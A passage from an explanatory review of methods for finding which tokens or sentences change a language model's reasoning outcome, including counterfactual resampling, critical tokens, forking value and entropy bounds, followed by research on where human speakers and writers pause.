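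To measure a sentence's importance, Bogdan and colleagues generated 100 continuations that kept the sentence and 100 that started just before it, where the model wrote a new sentence instead. They discarded the continuations in which the new sentence meant much the same as the old one. The sentence's "counterfactual importance" is the difference between the two distributions of final answers. Planning and uncertainty management sentences ranked highest on this measure, above sentences that calculate or recall facts. The ranking was similar for a smaller model based on Llama, tested on the same ten problems.

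An older method, which interrupts the model after each sentence and makes it answer immediately, gives the opposite ranking. Calculations then seem to matter most, because a finished calculation brings the model close to the answer, while a plan doesn't help if the model can't carry it out. Resampling lets the model carry out the plan, and a decision to convert a number to decimal makes the later arithmetic almost inevitable. The answer requires that arithmetic, but the plan determined that the model would do it.

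In one problem, the model had to say how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasoned that five digits of four bits each make 20, which is wrong because the leading 6 is 0110 in binary and the initial zero doesn't count. The model's chance of success fell steadily from the sixth sentence to the twelfth, then rose sharply in the thirteenth, when it suggested converting the number to decimal instead. The conversion gave 419,430, which has 19 binary digits. Forcing an immediate answer after the thirteenth sentence would not have revealed that sentence's importance, because the model hadn't converted anything yet.

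The researchers plotted the category averages without giving the numbers, but they did report some effects of one sentence on another. In a problem about page numbers, a plan to count the 4s in the units place raised the probability that the model would later write "Starting with the 4's" by 39 percentage points. The doubt "Wait, that seems quite a large difference" raised the probability of each of five later checks by 25 to 32 points. The calculation that prompted this doubt, a subtraction, also raised the probability of each of those checks, by 16 to 28 points.

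As a check, Bogdan and colleagues blocked the model's attention to one sentence at a time and measured how the probabilities of later tokens changed. The results correlated with those from resampling in 19 of the 20 solutions, but the correlation was weak, averaging 0.20. It averaged 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart.

Ten problems is a small sample, and the way they were selected made important sentences easier to find. If a model always solves a problem, no sentence it is likely to write can change whether it succeeds. The importance measure also leaves out how often the model would have written something different, whereas the forking value combines that chance with the size of the effect. The importance estimate is unreliable when few of the 100 replacements differ in meaning from the original sentence.

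The ranking may not hold outside mathematics either. *Understanding Reasoning with Thought Anchors and Probes* applied the method to legal reasoning and found that the most important sentences mainly recalled facts. That makes sense if the dispute is about what an indictment establishes rather than which approach to take. Political summaries may well be closer to legal reasoning, since much of their slant comes from which facts they include. Bogdan, Macar and others have since resampled a model's decisions about blackmail, where the outcome concerns values.

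### Critical tokens in wrong solutions

In *Critical Tokens Matter*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2024) looked for the point where a wrong solution becomes hopeless. They took 100 wrong solutions by Llama-3-8B from each of two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and the harder MATH, and generated 64 continuations after every token. The critical token is the first one after which none of the 64 continuations is correct, provided that fewer than 5% are correct after every later token. In their main example, no continuation is correct once the model writes that someone "owed" a sum, but the model often gets the right answer when the researchers steer it to "paid" instead.

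All 100 MATH solutions and 99 of the 100 from GSM8K contained a critical token. This alone proves little, because a wrong solution ends with a wrong answer, so its chance of success must reach zero by the last token.

The replacement test is better evidence. Lin and colleagues went back to the critical token, banned it, and let the model choose another. About 30% of the new solutions were correct, and for more than 90% of the problems, at least one of 64 new solutions was correct. They did not compare this with replacing random tokens, but *Finding the Cracks* (2026) did. It used a different procedure to pick candidate critical tokens in 100 wrong solutions, and replacing them raised accuracy significantly more than replacing random tokens.

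In 65% of the GSM8K solutions and 87% of the MATH solutions, the critical token was not the one that human annotators had marked as the error. In MATH, it came before the marked error in 56 cases and after it in 31. When it comes first, the model is already following a line of reasoning that will fail, but it has not yet written anything that an annotator would call wrong. When it comes later, the model has made a mistake but could still have corrected it.

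Numbers and mathematical operators made up 45 of the 100 critical tokens in GSM8K and 56 of the 100 in MATH. This seems to contradict *Thought Anchors*, which ranked calculations low. Much of the difference is probably due to the models used. Llama-3-8B was a base model that rarely checked its work, so one wrong digit could make the final answer wrong. The models in *Thought Anchors* often rechecked their work, so a single slip mattered less. If this explanation is right, which tokens matter depends partly on how well a model can recover from mistakes, and findings from 2024 may not apply to the models of 2026.

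Testing tokens by resampling takes a lot of computation. Lin and colleagues generated an average of about 580,000 extra tokens for each GSM8K solution and 7.6 million for each MATH solution. As a substitute, they trained one copy of the model on correct solutions and another on incorrect ones, then looked for tokens to which only the second copy assigned a high probability. They estimate that this takes 0.002% as much computation as resampling. *Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?* describes a way to predict a sentence's importance from the model's internal activations. Entropy would be simpler than either method because it requires no extra training, but it can replace resampling only if uncertain tokens change the outcome.

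### Two meanings of "forking token"

Bigelow and colleagues call a token a forking token only if resampling shows that another likely token would lead to a very different outcome. Wang and colleagues use the term for every token above their entropy threshold of 0.672 nats, reasoning that such tokens "often lead to different potential branches".

One paper shows that forking tokens change the outcome, and the other shows that forking tokens are the most uncertain fifth of all tokens. A reader who concludes that the most uncertain fifth change the outcome is assuming, without evidence, that the two papers are about the same set of tokens.

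That is unlikely, because a fifth of a 400-token answer is 80 tokens, while the curves in *Forking Fast* are smooth except for a few sharp changes.

Some tokens satisfy both definitions. In one of the MMLU texts, GPT-3.5 wrote "9" as the first digit of an acceleration, which led to the wrong answer. The "9" had a probability of 54%, while "8", which would have started the right answer, had 29%. Those two probabilities alone contribute 0.69 nats of entropy, so the position passes Wang and colleagues' threshold.

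Other tokens meet only one of these criteria. The choice of synonym at position A in the rent-control example has high entropy but isn't a fork. Conversely, if one token has a probability of 95% and the other, at 5%, would lead to a different answer, the entropy is only 0.20 nats, but survival analysis would count the position as a hazard.

*Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) uses the name in yet another sense, for the positions where its method starts new lines of reasoning, which it selects using the model's confidence. The most common tokens at these positions are variables, digits and operators such as "=" and "+", whereas Wang and colleagues' list has words such as "however" and "because".

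Even when forks are defined by outcomes, which tokens count as forks depends on the outcome the researchers choose. The bracket in the electricity problem is a fork if the outcome is the final answer, because the answer could be $3,528 or $504. Lin and colleagues instead use whether the answer is correct, and by that measure the choice between the bracket and "by" may make no difference. A test of the rent-control summary would need an outcome that captures values, such as which side a reader thinks the summary favours. None of the seven tasks in the 2024 study has such an outcome.

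With such an outcome, Forking Paths Analysis could test position B, since "protect" and "restrict" are both likely. It would skip position C, because the summary has only a 1% chance of opening with the landlords' side and the method generates no continuations from options below 5%. Resampling sentences has a similar problem, because only about one in 100 new openings would begin with the landlords. To find out how the near-certain choice at C affects the rest of the summary, researchers would have to force the unlikely opening.

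## How well does entropy predict which tokens matter?

Entropy takes almost no compute, while resampling every token of one solution to find which ones change the outcome can take millions of generated tokens. Low entropy can rule tokens out, because a position where the model was almost certain to write a particular token adds very little to the variation in how its texts end. High entropy is much weaker evidence that a token matters, because the model may be undecided between tokens that lead to the same outcome.

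### The entropy bound

*Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* proves that low entropy limits how much a token can have to do with the outcome. Suppose a model is about to write a token X, and a program will later give the finished solution a reward R of 1 or 0. The mutual information between X and R is the amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other:

I(X; R) = H(X) − H(X | R)

All three quantities take the text so far as given. H(X) is the token entropy. H(X | R) is the uncertainty about the token that would remain for someone who had seen the reward but not the token. This remaining uncertainty can't be negative, so

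I(X; R) ≤ H(X)

Arumugam and colleagues had applied the same reasoning to reinforcement learning in general in 2021.

For example, suppose a model chooses between two equally likely tokens, and its solution will be correct 90% of the time after the first and 10% of the time after the second. The entropy is 1 bit. Learning that the solution was correct raises the probability that the model wrote the first token from 50% to 90%. The remaining uncertainty is 0.47 bits, so the token and the reward share 0.53 bits of information. If the solution were equally likely to be correct after either token, they would share none, although the entropy would still be 1 bit. The paper accordingly calls its condition "necessary rather than sufficient".

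A reward with two possible values carries at most 1 bit of information, so any part of a token's entropy above 1 bit must concern something else. At position A in the rent-control example, the model chooses among three synonyms for "large" and the entropy is 1.56 bits, so at least 0.56 bits are irrelevant to any single yes-or-no outcome.

The bound applies to averages, so it doesn't rule out rare tokens that matter a lot. If a model has one chance in a thousand of writing a token that would ruin its solution, the entropy is about 0.01 bits, and the mutual information between the choice of token and the reward can be no higher.

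### Forking value

Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *CreditFilter*, use a measure that is easier to estimate by resampling. Let π(k) be the probability that the model writes token k next, and Q(k) the probability that its solution will be correct if it does. V is the average of the Q(k), weighted by π(k), so it is the chance of success before the model chooses. The forking value is the variance of the chance of success over the possible next tokens:

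ν = Σ π(k) (Q(k) − V)²

Suppose the model writes one token with probability 0.6 and then succeeds 90% of the time, or another with probability 0.4 and then succeeds 40% of the time. V is 0.70, and the forking value is 0.6 × 0.2² + 0.4 × 0.3² = 0.06.

The variance of any quantity is half the average squared difference between two independent draws of it. Imagine drawing the next token twice from the same position. If both draws give the same token, the difference in the chance of success is zero, so only draws that differ contribute. The forking value is therefore the product of two factors:

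ν = C × κ

C = 1 − Σ π(k)²

κ = ½ × the average of (Q(k) − Q(l))² over pairs of draws with k ≠ l

C is the fork probability, the chance that the two draws differ. κ is the fork consequence, half the mean squared difference in success between two tokens that differ. In the example, C is 1 − 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.48 and κ is ½ × 0.5² = 0.125, so their product is again 0.06. The model's probabilities are enough to compute C, but estimating κ requires sampling many continuations after each token.

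The table compares this position with two others, also invented.

| Token probabilities | Chance of success after each | Entropy in bits | Fork probability | Fork consequence | Forking value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.60, 0.40 | 0.9, 0.4 | 0.97 | 0.48 | 0.125 | 0.060 |
| 0.50, 0.50 | 0.7, 0.7 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.99, 0.01 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.320 | 0.006 |

The second position has the highest entropy but no forking value. The third has the largest consequence but only about a tenth of the first position's forking value, because the model almost never takes the other branch. In general, the forking value can't exceed half the fork probability, and the fork probability can't exceed the entropy in nats.

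This limit applies to position C, where the summary opens with the tenants' side 99% of the time. Even if the opening completely determined some yes-or-no outcome, the forking value there would be only about 0.01. The opening can still be important, because forking value measures how much a choice makes the outcome vary between runs. A model that nearly always makes the same choice produces little variation, however one-sided that choice is.

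### Why forking values have a fixed total

Each token the model writes raises or lowers its chance of success, until the solution ends and the chance is either 1 or 0. Before any given token, the average change is zero, because V is already the average over everything the model might write next. This is true whatever happened earlier, so the changes at different positions are uncorrelated, and the variance of their sum is the sum of their variances. The changes add up to the difference between the final reward and the initial chance of success, V₁. The variance of each change, given the text before it, is the forking value at that position. Hence

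Σ E[ν] = Var(R) = V₁(1 − V₁)

In the first example, V₁ is 0.70, so the total variance is 0.21. The first token accounts for 0.06. After that token, the model's chance of success is either 90% (with probability 0.6), which leaves a variance of 0.09, or 40% (with probability 0.4), which leaves 0.24. Later tokens account for the weighted average of these, 0.15.

Zhao and colleagues use a simpler case to show that you can't tell from entropy how the total forking value is divided between tokens. A model writes two tokens, each an even choice between two options, and the reward depends only on the second. Both positions have the same entropy and the same fork probability, but the first has a forking value of 0 and the second has the full 0.25.

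The total is at most 0.25, so the average forking value in a solution of 1,000 tokens is at most about 0.00025. Most tokens must therefore have very little effect on whether the solution succeeds. If the model always solves a problem, or never does, the total is zero. The identity holds on average over the model's possible solutions to a problem, so a particular solution may contain more or less forking value.

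### Where the forking value is

The identity doesn't determine whether the forking value falls on uncertain tokens. Zhao and colleagues tested this by resampling mathematics solutions by Qwen3-8B-Base, the version of Qwen3-8B without post-training. They ranked the positions in each solution by entropy and tested 24 positions in each of 294 correct and 672 wrong solutions. At each position, they took the token the model had written and the three most likely alternatives, then generated eight continuations after each of these four tokens.

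In correct solutions, the most uncertain 10% of positions held half the forking value, and the most uncertain 20% held 68%. In wrong solutions, the top 20% held 63%. A second, larger measurement used more alternatives per position and 48 continuations after each, for a total of nearly three billion generated tokens. In that measurement, the top 20% held 62% in correct solutions and 82% in wrong ones. In all four estimates, the top 20% held at least three times its proportional share.

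Much of this follows from the fork probability, which is one of the two factors in the forking value. In correct solutions, the fork probability averaged 0.64 in the most uncertain 2.5% of positions, 0.31 in positions ranked between 15% and 20%, and 0.008 in those ranked between 60% and 80%. It roughly halved with every 11 percentage points of rank, so the forking value had to shrink in the tail.

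The fork consequence is the more informative measurement because the mathematics doesn't require it to rise with entropy, and over most of the range it doesn't appear to. The table shows estimates from the larger measurement, in thousandths. The percentage-point differences express each consequence as a typical (root mean square) gap between the chances of success after two different tokens.

| Rank by entropy | Consequence, correct solutions | Typical difference | Consequence, wrong solutions | Typical difference |
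| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top 0.25% | 9.45 | 13.7 points | 1.95 | 6.2 points |
| 0.5% to 2.5% | 3.29 | 8.1 points | 0.73 | 3.8 points |
| 2.5% to 20% | 1.56 | 5.6 points | 0.31 | 2.5 points |
| Remaining 80% | 3.79 | 8.7 points | 0.13 | 1.6 points |

Choosing a different token has about six times the effect in the top 0.25% of positions by entropy, roughly two tokens per solution, as it does in positions between the top 2.5% and 20%. Outside that top group, entropy is a good guide to whether the model might have written something else, but it poorly predicts how much the difference would matter.

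These averages can hide a few forks that have large effects. A typical difference of 5.6 points could mean that every fork changes the chance of success by about that much, or that one fork in a hundred changes it by 56 points and the rest have no effect. *Forking Fast* reports smooth curves with occasional jumps, which suggests that the second case is closer to the truth.

The estimates for the remaining 80% of positions are too noisy to show a trend. Forks are rare there, so each estimate of their consequence depends on only a few. In correct solutions, the positions between 30% and 40% account for about a fifth of the estimated forking value, but the 95% interval for that band runs from 0.10 to 1.63 thousandths. A reviewer who ignored everything outside the top fifth might miss several important tokens or hardly any.

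The smaller measurement's estimated forking values also add up to 2.4 to 3 times the total that the identity allows. Zhao and colleagues use only the shape of the distribution, which stays the same if the excess is proportional at every rank. In the 2.5% of positions where the model was most uncertain, the four tokens they tested covered on average only 69% of the probability in correct solutions and 48% in wrong ones.

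It is unclear how far the result extends to other models. Zhao and colleagues tested seven more, and in all of them the fork probability fell steadily with rank, though much more slowly in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They had 60 to 120 solutions per model, too few to measure the distribution of forking value precisely. In the post-trained version of Qwen3-8B, the average forking value was 0.00031 in the top 10% of positions and 0.00034 in the next 30%. The difference may be noise, but these figures provide no evidence that forking value is concentrated at the top in the kind of model people use.

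### Planning tokens

Forking value depends on whether a token affects the final answer. Wang, Xu and colleagues instead looked at a token's role in the reasoning, and compared their planning tokens with the 30% of tokens that had the highest entropy. More than half of the planning tokens were in this high-entropy group, but fewer than 10% of the group were planning tokens. The researchers suggest that many of the other high-entropy tokens vary the phrasing or the calculation without changing the approach.

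The 10% figure is low partly because planning tokens are rare. They make up less than a tenth of the top 30% of tokens by entropy, or less than 3% of all tokens. More than half of all planning tokens are in that top 30%, so planning tokens make up less than 6% of the text. Even if all of them had high entropy, they would make up less than a fifth of the top 30%.

Both figures also depend on the researchers' list of planning phrases, which includes only kinds of phrase that recur across many successful solutions. An unusual change of plan wouldn't be on the list, so its tokens would count as execution. Every token in a listed phrase counts as planning, even easily predicted ones like the "a" in "let's try a different approach". This probably explains some of the planning tokens with low entropy.

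The most uncertain fifth of tokens holds about two-thirds of the forking value, although nine in ten uncertain tokens play no part in planning. Both findings can be true because the two-thirds is a share of the total effect on correctness, and a small number of tokens can produce most of that effect. In a solution of 1,000 tokens, for example, the top fifth contains 200. Ten of these could account for nearly all the forking value, and the other 190 could be choices of wording.

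Tokens that do no planning can also affect the answer. Digits, for example, are execution tokens, and Lin and colleagues found many of them among the tokens after which a solution could no longer succeed. The share of uncertain tokens that matter for correctness may therefore be higher than the share involved in planning. Selecting by entropy would catch most of the forking value in these mathematics solutions, but it would also pick up many tokens with little or none.

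### Differences of wording and differences of meaning

If much of a model's uncertainty is about wording, one remedy is to measure its uncertainty over meanings instead, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar call semantic entropy in *Semantic Uncertainty*. The model answers a question several times, and a second model groups the answers that imply one another. The researchers then compute entropy over the groups. If a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.3 and "The capital is Paris" with 0.2, the entropy over wordings is 1.49 bits, but the semantic entropy is zero because all three answers fall in one group.

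In the rent-control summary, this would remove the false alarm at position A, because "big", "sizeable" and "substantial" would fall into one group and the entropy would drop from 1.56 bits to zero. Position B would probably keep its 1 bit, since a sentence about the increases tenants would avoid doesn't imply one about the rents owners could no longer charge.

Semantic entropy has more trouble with loaded synonyms. A model that groups sentences by the facts they state might put "the party passed the overhaul" together with "the party pushed through the overhaul". Semantic entropy would then be zero, although the two sentences give different impressions of the party. The measure separates meaning from wording, but people sometimes care about wording too. It also requires several samples for every position tested, so it loses the main advantage of token entropy, which is that it needs little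 compute.

Wang, Xu and colleagues use the same name for a different measure, the entropy of how often each planning phrase occurs in a model's solutions. It measures the variety of plans across a whole collection of solutions, so it can't pick out a position in one of them. But their results do show why average token entropy can mislead. When they trained MiMo-VL, a model that handles both images and text, token entropy collapsed while the variety of planning phrases remained high. Most tokens are execution tokens, and as the model's arithmetic becomes more predictable, these tokens lower the average even if its plans are as varied as before.

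*What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* (2026) separates the kinds of uncertainty at each position by treating the next-token distribution as a mixture of three choices: whether to write a structural word or continue the content, which structural word to use, and which content to write. In a constructed example, the choice of connective between two thoughts is uncertain, but the uncertainty about the content is only 0.08 nats. In the middle of a calculation, there is little uncertainty about structural words, and the uncertainty about the content is 1.34 nats. A "thus" or "wait" can therefore have high entropy even when there is almost no uncertainty about the content that follows.

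This may be true of some of the connectives on Wang, Yu and colleagues' list of uncertain words. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* also cites a possibly relevant finding by Candussio and colleagues, who compared ways of choosing which parts of a chain of thought to cut. Once they had removed distortions caused by formatting and numbers, choosing by entropy was no better than choosing at random.

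### Entropy against measured influence

A more direct test is to find the tokens whose replacement changes the answer and count how many have high entropy. Li, Kang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning*, using 500 solutions by Qwen2.5-7B. They replaced one token at a time with the model's second choice and had the model complete the solution by always picking the most likely next token. If a correct answer became wrong, they counted the original token as causal.

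They then ranked all the tokens in three ways and checked how many causal tokens appeared near the top of each ranking. The first ranking used entropy. The second used masking, which replaces a token with a blank and measures how much the model's probabilities for the final answer change. The third used gradients to approximate masking, which needs much less computation. At every cut-off, the entropy ranking found substantially fewer causal tokens than either of the others.

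This is the clearest evidence that entropy is a poor substitute for a causal test, but the comparison put entropy at a disadvantage. Li and colleagues substituted the second choice whether its probability was 40% or 0.1%, so their test measures something close to the fork consequence and ignores the fork probability. Zhao and colleagues found that the consequence was roughly flat over most of the entropy ranking, so entropy should predict it poorly. Entropy might do better at finding tokens with a high forking value, which also depends on how often the model would take the other branch. Li and colleagues also used only one continuation per replacement, so an answer could change because the model completed the text differently and not because of the substituted token.

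Masking has a different weakness, which is that it doesn't show whether the model might have written something else. *Beyond Uniform Credit* (2026) masks whole spans of reasoning and records how far the probability of the correct answer drops, which takes 5 to 10 passes through the model per solution instead of 200 to 500. A large drop means only that the answer depends on the masked text. If a model has worked out that a total is 19 and copies the number into its next line, masking the copy could lower the probability a lot, even though the copy isn't a fork, because the model was almost certain to write it.

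Other results are mixed. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* cites Deng and colleagues (2025), who estimated a reward for each token and found that the tokens carrying reward overlapped with high-entropy positions by more than 90%. *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (2026) scores tokens by a counterfactual shift. "So", "But" and "Therefore" are common among tokens with large shifts, while commas, digits and equals signs dominate the near-zero group. This agrees with the entropy word lists, but the same word can appear in both groups. "The" had a large positive shift 15,368 times and a near-zero one 54,457 times, so a list of important words wouldn't reliably identify important positions.

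*Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reviews several of these disagreements and finds no consensus on whether high-entropy tokens mark genuine forks or only a model's uncertainty. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) first discards tokens with very low entropy, then scores each remaining token by how much it contributes to its own sentence and the text just after it. It ranks these tokens by a combination of this score and their entropy. The bound supports the first step, which uses entropy to rule tokens out. However, this step would discard position C, as would any filter based on entropy.

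### Evidence from outside mathematics

Nearly all of these measurements come from mathematics problems with checkable answers. The formulas apply more widely, because forking value requires only an outcome scored between 0 and 1, such as a reader's judgement of a summary. But the measured shares may not carry over to ordinary prose, because a model has many more ways to say the same thing there.

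Zhao and colleagues suspect that this kind of freedom makes entropy less useful even in mathematics. They think that when a model's average entropy rises during training, many of its high-entropy tokens are interchangeable wording, and ranking by entropy no longer finds the forks. Their training method therefore relies less on the ranking once the average passes 1.5 nats, and ignores it above 3. This is a hypothesis, and they haven't tested it on other kinds of text. If it is right, the ranking would be less reliable on stories written by base models, since two of the three base models that Cheng and colleagues measured averaged 2 nats or more on stories. The instruction-tuned versions averaged between 0.8 and 1.1 nats, which is below the 1.5-nat threshold but well above the average for mathematics.

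## Where do human writers pause, and what does a pause show?

Psychologists have long treated people's hesitations in producing language as evidence of choice. In 1958 the psycholinguist Frieda Goldman-Eisler, who timed the silences in recorded speech, reported that speakers tend to pause before words that are hard to predict. She later wrote that such pauses involve "acts of choice". If the same is true of writing, writers should pause at the kind of place where a model has high entropy, and their pauses might show whether they are weighing up what to say there.

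Later research supports her finding that speakers hesitate more often before unpredictable words, but it gives less support to her interpretation. Writers also pause because they type slowly, are reading something or can't recall a spelling, and they seem to make many choices without pausing.

### Hesitation and the next word in speech

Goldman-Eisler measured predictability with a guessing game devised by Claude Shannon. Judges saw the start of a transcribed sentence and guessed each following word in turn. A word's transitional probability was the share of guesses that were correct. Beattie and Butterworth (1979), in *Contextual Probability and Word Frequency as Determinants of Pauses and Errors*, report that 28 of the 34 words that followed a silent pause in her study had a transitional probability of 0.10 or less.

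They also report that critics disputed her statistics and objected that she had used only grammatical, well-constructed sentences, which are not typical of spontaneous speech. Her method also left out pauses between sentences, which are common. In 1972 she found that pauses of more than half a second separated 77.9% of the sentences in spontaneous speech.

Beattie and Butterworth raised another objection. Unpredictable words also tend to be rare, and people retrieve rare words more slowly even when they have no choice to make, such as when they name an object in a picture. Goldman-Eisler's speakers might have paused to search their memories for a word they had already chosen. But a word can be unpredictable without being rare. In "Too many cooks spoil the soup", "soup" is less predictable than "broth" but more common.

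To separate them, Beattie and Butterworth analysed recordings of three people, each arguing for a proposition they had picked and agreed with. The researchers removed every fifth word from the transcripts and asked five judges to fill in the blanks. They made five versions so that every word was blank in one and received a score from 0 to 5. Unlike Goldman-Eisler's judges, these judges could also see the words after the blank. The analysis covered 253 content words, mainly nouns, verbs and adjectives, and counted both silences of more than 200 milliseconds and fillers such as "um".

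The speakers hesitated before 28% of the 100 words that at most one judge had guessed, and before 16% of the 153 easier ones. Among words that each make up less than a thousandth of ordinary English, the figures were 30% and 15%, so rarity alone doesn't explain the difference. Beattie and Butterworth also compared rare and common words of similar predictability and found no significant difference in hesitation. They concluded that some hesitations reflect a choice between words.

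The evidence against an effect of word frequency on hesitation is weaker than that conclusion suggests. Among the hard-to-guess words, speakers hesitated before 38.5% of the rare ones and 21.3% of the others. This gap is slightly larger than the one for predictability, but it was not statistically significant in a sample of only 100 words.

*Lexical access in talk* (2002) argues that the 1979 results are much less robust than they appear, and repeats the test with all 292 words of 12 spontaneous sentences. Predictability again had an overall effect on pauses within sentences. Word frequency had no overall effect, but it did matter for content words that the judges sometimes guessed.

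The effect of predictability therefore seems real but modest. In the 1979 data, speakers produced 72 of the 100 least predictable words without hesitating, so anyone who used hesitations to find unpredictable words would miss most of them. Nearly half of the hesitations came before words that at least two of the five judges had guessed.

Shriberg and Stolcke (1996), in *Word Predictability After Hesitations*, replaced the judges with statistics from two large collections of speech, one of people asking a computer about air travel and the other of telephone conversations. The hesitations were "uh", "um" and repetitions such as "on the on the". A simple language model estimated each word's probability from the one or two words before it.

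Words after a hesitation had significantly lower probabilities, and so higher surprisal. Shriberg and Stolcke then matched the hesitant and fluent cases so that the preceding words were the same in both. This held entropy constant, because the model computes entropy from the preceding words alone. The difference shrank but remained significant, so speakers were more likely to hesitate before a less probable word even when entropy was the same.

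They also tested entropy directly by computing, for each common word in the telephone conversations, the entropy of the words that followed it and the probability that the speaker would hesitate after it. The rank correlation between the two ranged from 0.13 to 0.22, depending on how often a word had to occur to be included. Even at 0.22, entropy accounts for only about 5% of the variation in how the words rank by probability of hesitation. Entropy computed with a modern model, which uses much more of the preceding text, might correlate more strongly with hesitation. The test left out silent pauses and hesitations at the start of a sentence.

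A hesitation may also come well before the difficult word. In the telephone conversations, 17.8% of the word pairs in fluent sentences combined familiar words that never appeared together in the model's training data. In sentences with a hesitation, the share among the fluently spoken pairs was 20.7%, and the increase came after the first hesitation. The speakers may have been preparing an unusual phrase several words ahead. But words late in a sentence tend to be less predictable anyway, and Shriberg and Stolcke caution that their result doesn't show cause and effect.

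These measurements don't show what a speaker was thinking about during a particular hesitation. *To errr is human*, a paper on hesitations and other disfluencies in speech, classifies them by form because their cause or function is difficult or impossible to determine.

### Keystroke logs and the classic model of writing

Writers can pause more freely than speakers because no listener is waiting. Researchers study writers' pauses with keystroke logging, in which a program records every key press and when it occurs. The time between two successive key presses is called the interkey interval, and an interval longer than a chosen threshold counts as a pause.

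What counts as a pause depends on the minimum duration, or threshold, that a study sets. Medimorec and Risko (2017), in *Pauses in written composition*, note that most studies of adults use one or two seconds, but that others have used 500, 300 or 250 milliseconds, or no threshold at all. Roeser, De Maeyer and colleagues, in *Modelling typing disfluencies as finite mixture process*, call such thresholds arbitrary in principle.

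Researchers also disagree about where a pause begins and ends. A typist presses the space bar between two words, which splits the gap into two intervals. Suppose a writer waits 1.2 seconds before the space and 1.2 seconds after it. A researcher who adds the intervals records one pause of 2.4 seconds, while a researcher who keeps them separate records no pause above two seconds.

Much of the research interprets pauses through a model that Linda Flower and John Hayes published in 1980, which divides writing into three processes. In planning, writers set goals, come up with ideas and organise them. In translating, they turn the ideas into sentences. In reviewing, they evaluate and revise what they have written. Writers can switch between these processes at any time, so they may return to planning mid-sentence.

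Researchers who apply the model to keystroke logs often assume that writers plan or review during pauses and translate during bursts of typing. Hall, Baaijen and Galbraith (2022), in *Constructing theoretically informed measures of pause duration in experimentally manipulated writing*, point out that this treats writing sentences as a fairly passive step of putting finished thoughts into words. If that is right, writers make their decisions during long pauses. The log will separate thinking from writing less neatly if writers also work out what they think while they type.

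### Where students pause

Medimorec and Risko recorded 101 university students as each wrote an essay of about 500 words within 50 minutes. Half told the story of a memorable day, and the rest argued about mobile phone use in schools. The researchers counted pauses of three lengths and divided each count by the number of words, sentences or paragraphs in the essay.

| Place | 0.3 to 1 second | 1 to 2 seconds | Over 2 seconds |
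| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Between words | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Between sentences | 0.61 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Between paragraphs | 0.89 | 0.39 | 0.27 |

The students paused most often between paragraphs and least often between words, whichever length of pause the researchers counted. This is a common finding, and the usual explanation is that a new paragraph requires more planning than a new word.

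However, an essay has far more words than sentences, so most pauses still fall between words. At the rates in the table, and with the students' average of about 22 words per sentence, a 500-word essay would contain about 50 pauses of over two seconds between words and only about three between sentences. The true difference is probably smaller, because Medimorec and Risko timed sentence pauses from the full stop to the space bar and word pauses from the space bar to the next letter. Some pauses before a new sentence may therefore have counted as word pauses.

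Medimorec and Risko found that students who paused more often between words also used rarer words, even after adjusting for typing speed and type of essay. Students who paused more often between sentences wrote longer sentences, though this link was statistically significant only for pauses of one to two seconds. The researchers infer that writers mainly search for words when they pause between words and plan grammar when they pause between sentences. These are correlations across students, so they don't show that a particular pause came before a rare word or a long sentence.

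The study's comparison of essay types bears most directly on values, since an argument has to take a position and a story doesn't have to. Students who wrote arguments paused more often between words than those who wrote stories. The shortest pauses occurred 0.48 times per word in arguments and 0.40 in stories, and pauses of over two seconds occurred 0.11 times per word in arguments and 0.08 in stories. Arguments and stories did not differ significantly in pauses between sentences or between paragraphs, where one might expect writers to decide what to argue next.

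The extra pauses may have come from searching for words or typing slowly rather than from taking sides. The arguments contained much rarer words, and the students who wrote them typed more slowly within words, at 189 milliseconds per key compared with 171 for the other group. The researchers did not adjust for typing speed in this comparison.

### Copying, drafting and editing

Copying a text requires no decisions about what to say, so if pauses showed that writers were making such decisions, people should pause little while copying. Deane, Roth and colleagues tested this for the testing organisation ETS in *Behavioral Differences Between Retyping, Drafting, and Editing* (2018). At a school in the western United States, students aged about 13 or 14 retyped an article about *Huckleberry Finn*, drafted an essay on whether schools should sell junk food, and later edited that essay. The analysis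 included 371 students, but only 102 had usable logs for all three tasks. The table gives medians.

| Measure | Copying | Drafting | Editing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of time in pauses over 2 seconds | 45.1% | 72.7% | 98.1% |
| Interval within a word | 0.24 s | 0.22 s | 0.26 s |
| Pause before a word's first letter | 0.70 s | 0.50 s | 0.57 s |
| Pause before moving elsewhere to make a change | 3.9 s | 5.4 s | 11.7 s |

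The students spent more of their time in long pauses when drafting than when copying, as the classic model predicts. But long pauses still took up 45% of the time in copying, when the students had nothing to compose but had to look at the printed article, remember the next few words and find their place on the keyboard. Long pauses were most common in editing, when the students were mostly rereading to find mistakes.

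Pauses before individual words support the classic model even less, since they were longer in copying than in drafting. Pauses between sentences did not differ significantly across the three tasks. These medians don't match the study's abstract, which describes longer pauses at word and sentence boundaries in drafting. Writers did spend much more time before jumping to another part of the text when drafting (29.0% of the total) than when copying (5.8%).

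The length of intervals within words depends mainly on the typist. Students who had long intervals when they copied also tended to have long ones when they drafted, with a correlation of 0.81 between the tasks. For pauses before a word's first letter, the correlation was only 0.21. Deane and colleagues conclude that a pause can reflect quite different processes in different tasks. A researcher therefore has to know what the writer was trying to do before interpreting the log.

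The junk-food essay also shows that a log can omit the most value-laden decision in a text. Before drafting, the students spent a week on exercises about the issue, then wrote a plan and commented on each other's plans. Many of them had probably chosen a side by then. The median student spent only 1.2% of the drafting session on the pause before the first key press. If a student had already chosen a side, the log of the draft would contain no pause for that decision, even though the stance appears in the text. Position C in the rent-control example is similar, because the summary opens with the tenants' side even though the model's uncertainty was low there.

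### Slow typing and uncertain letters

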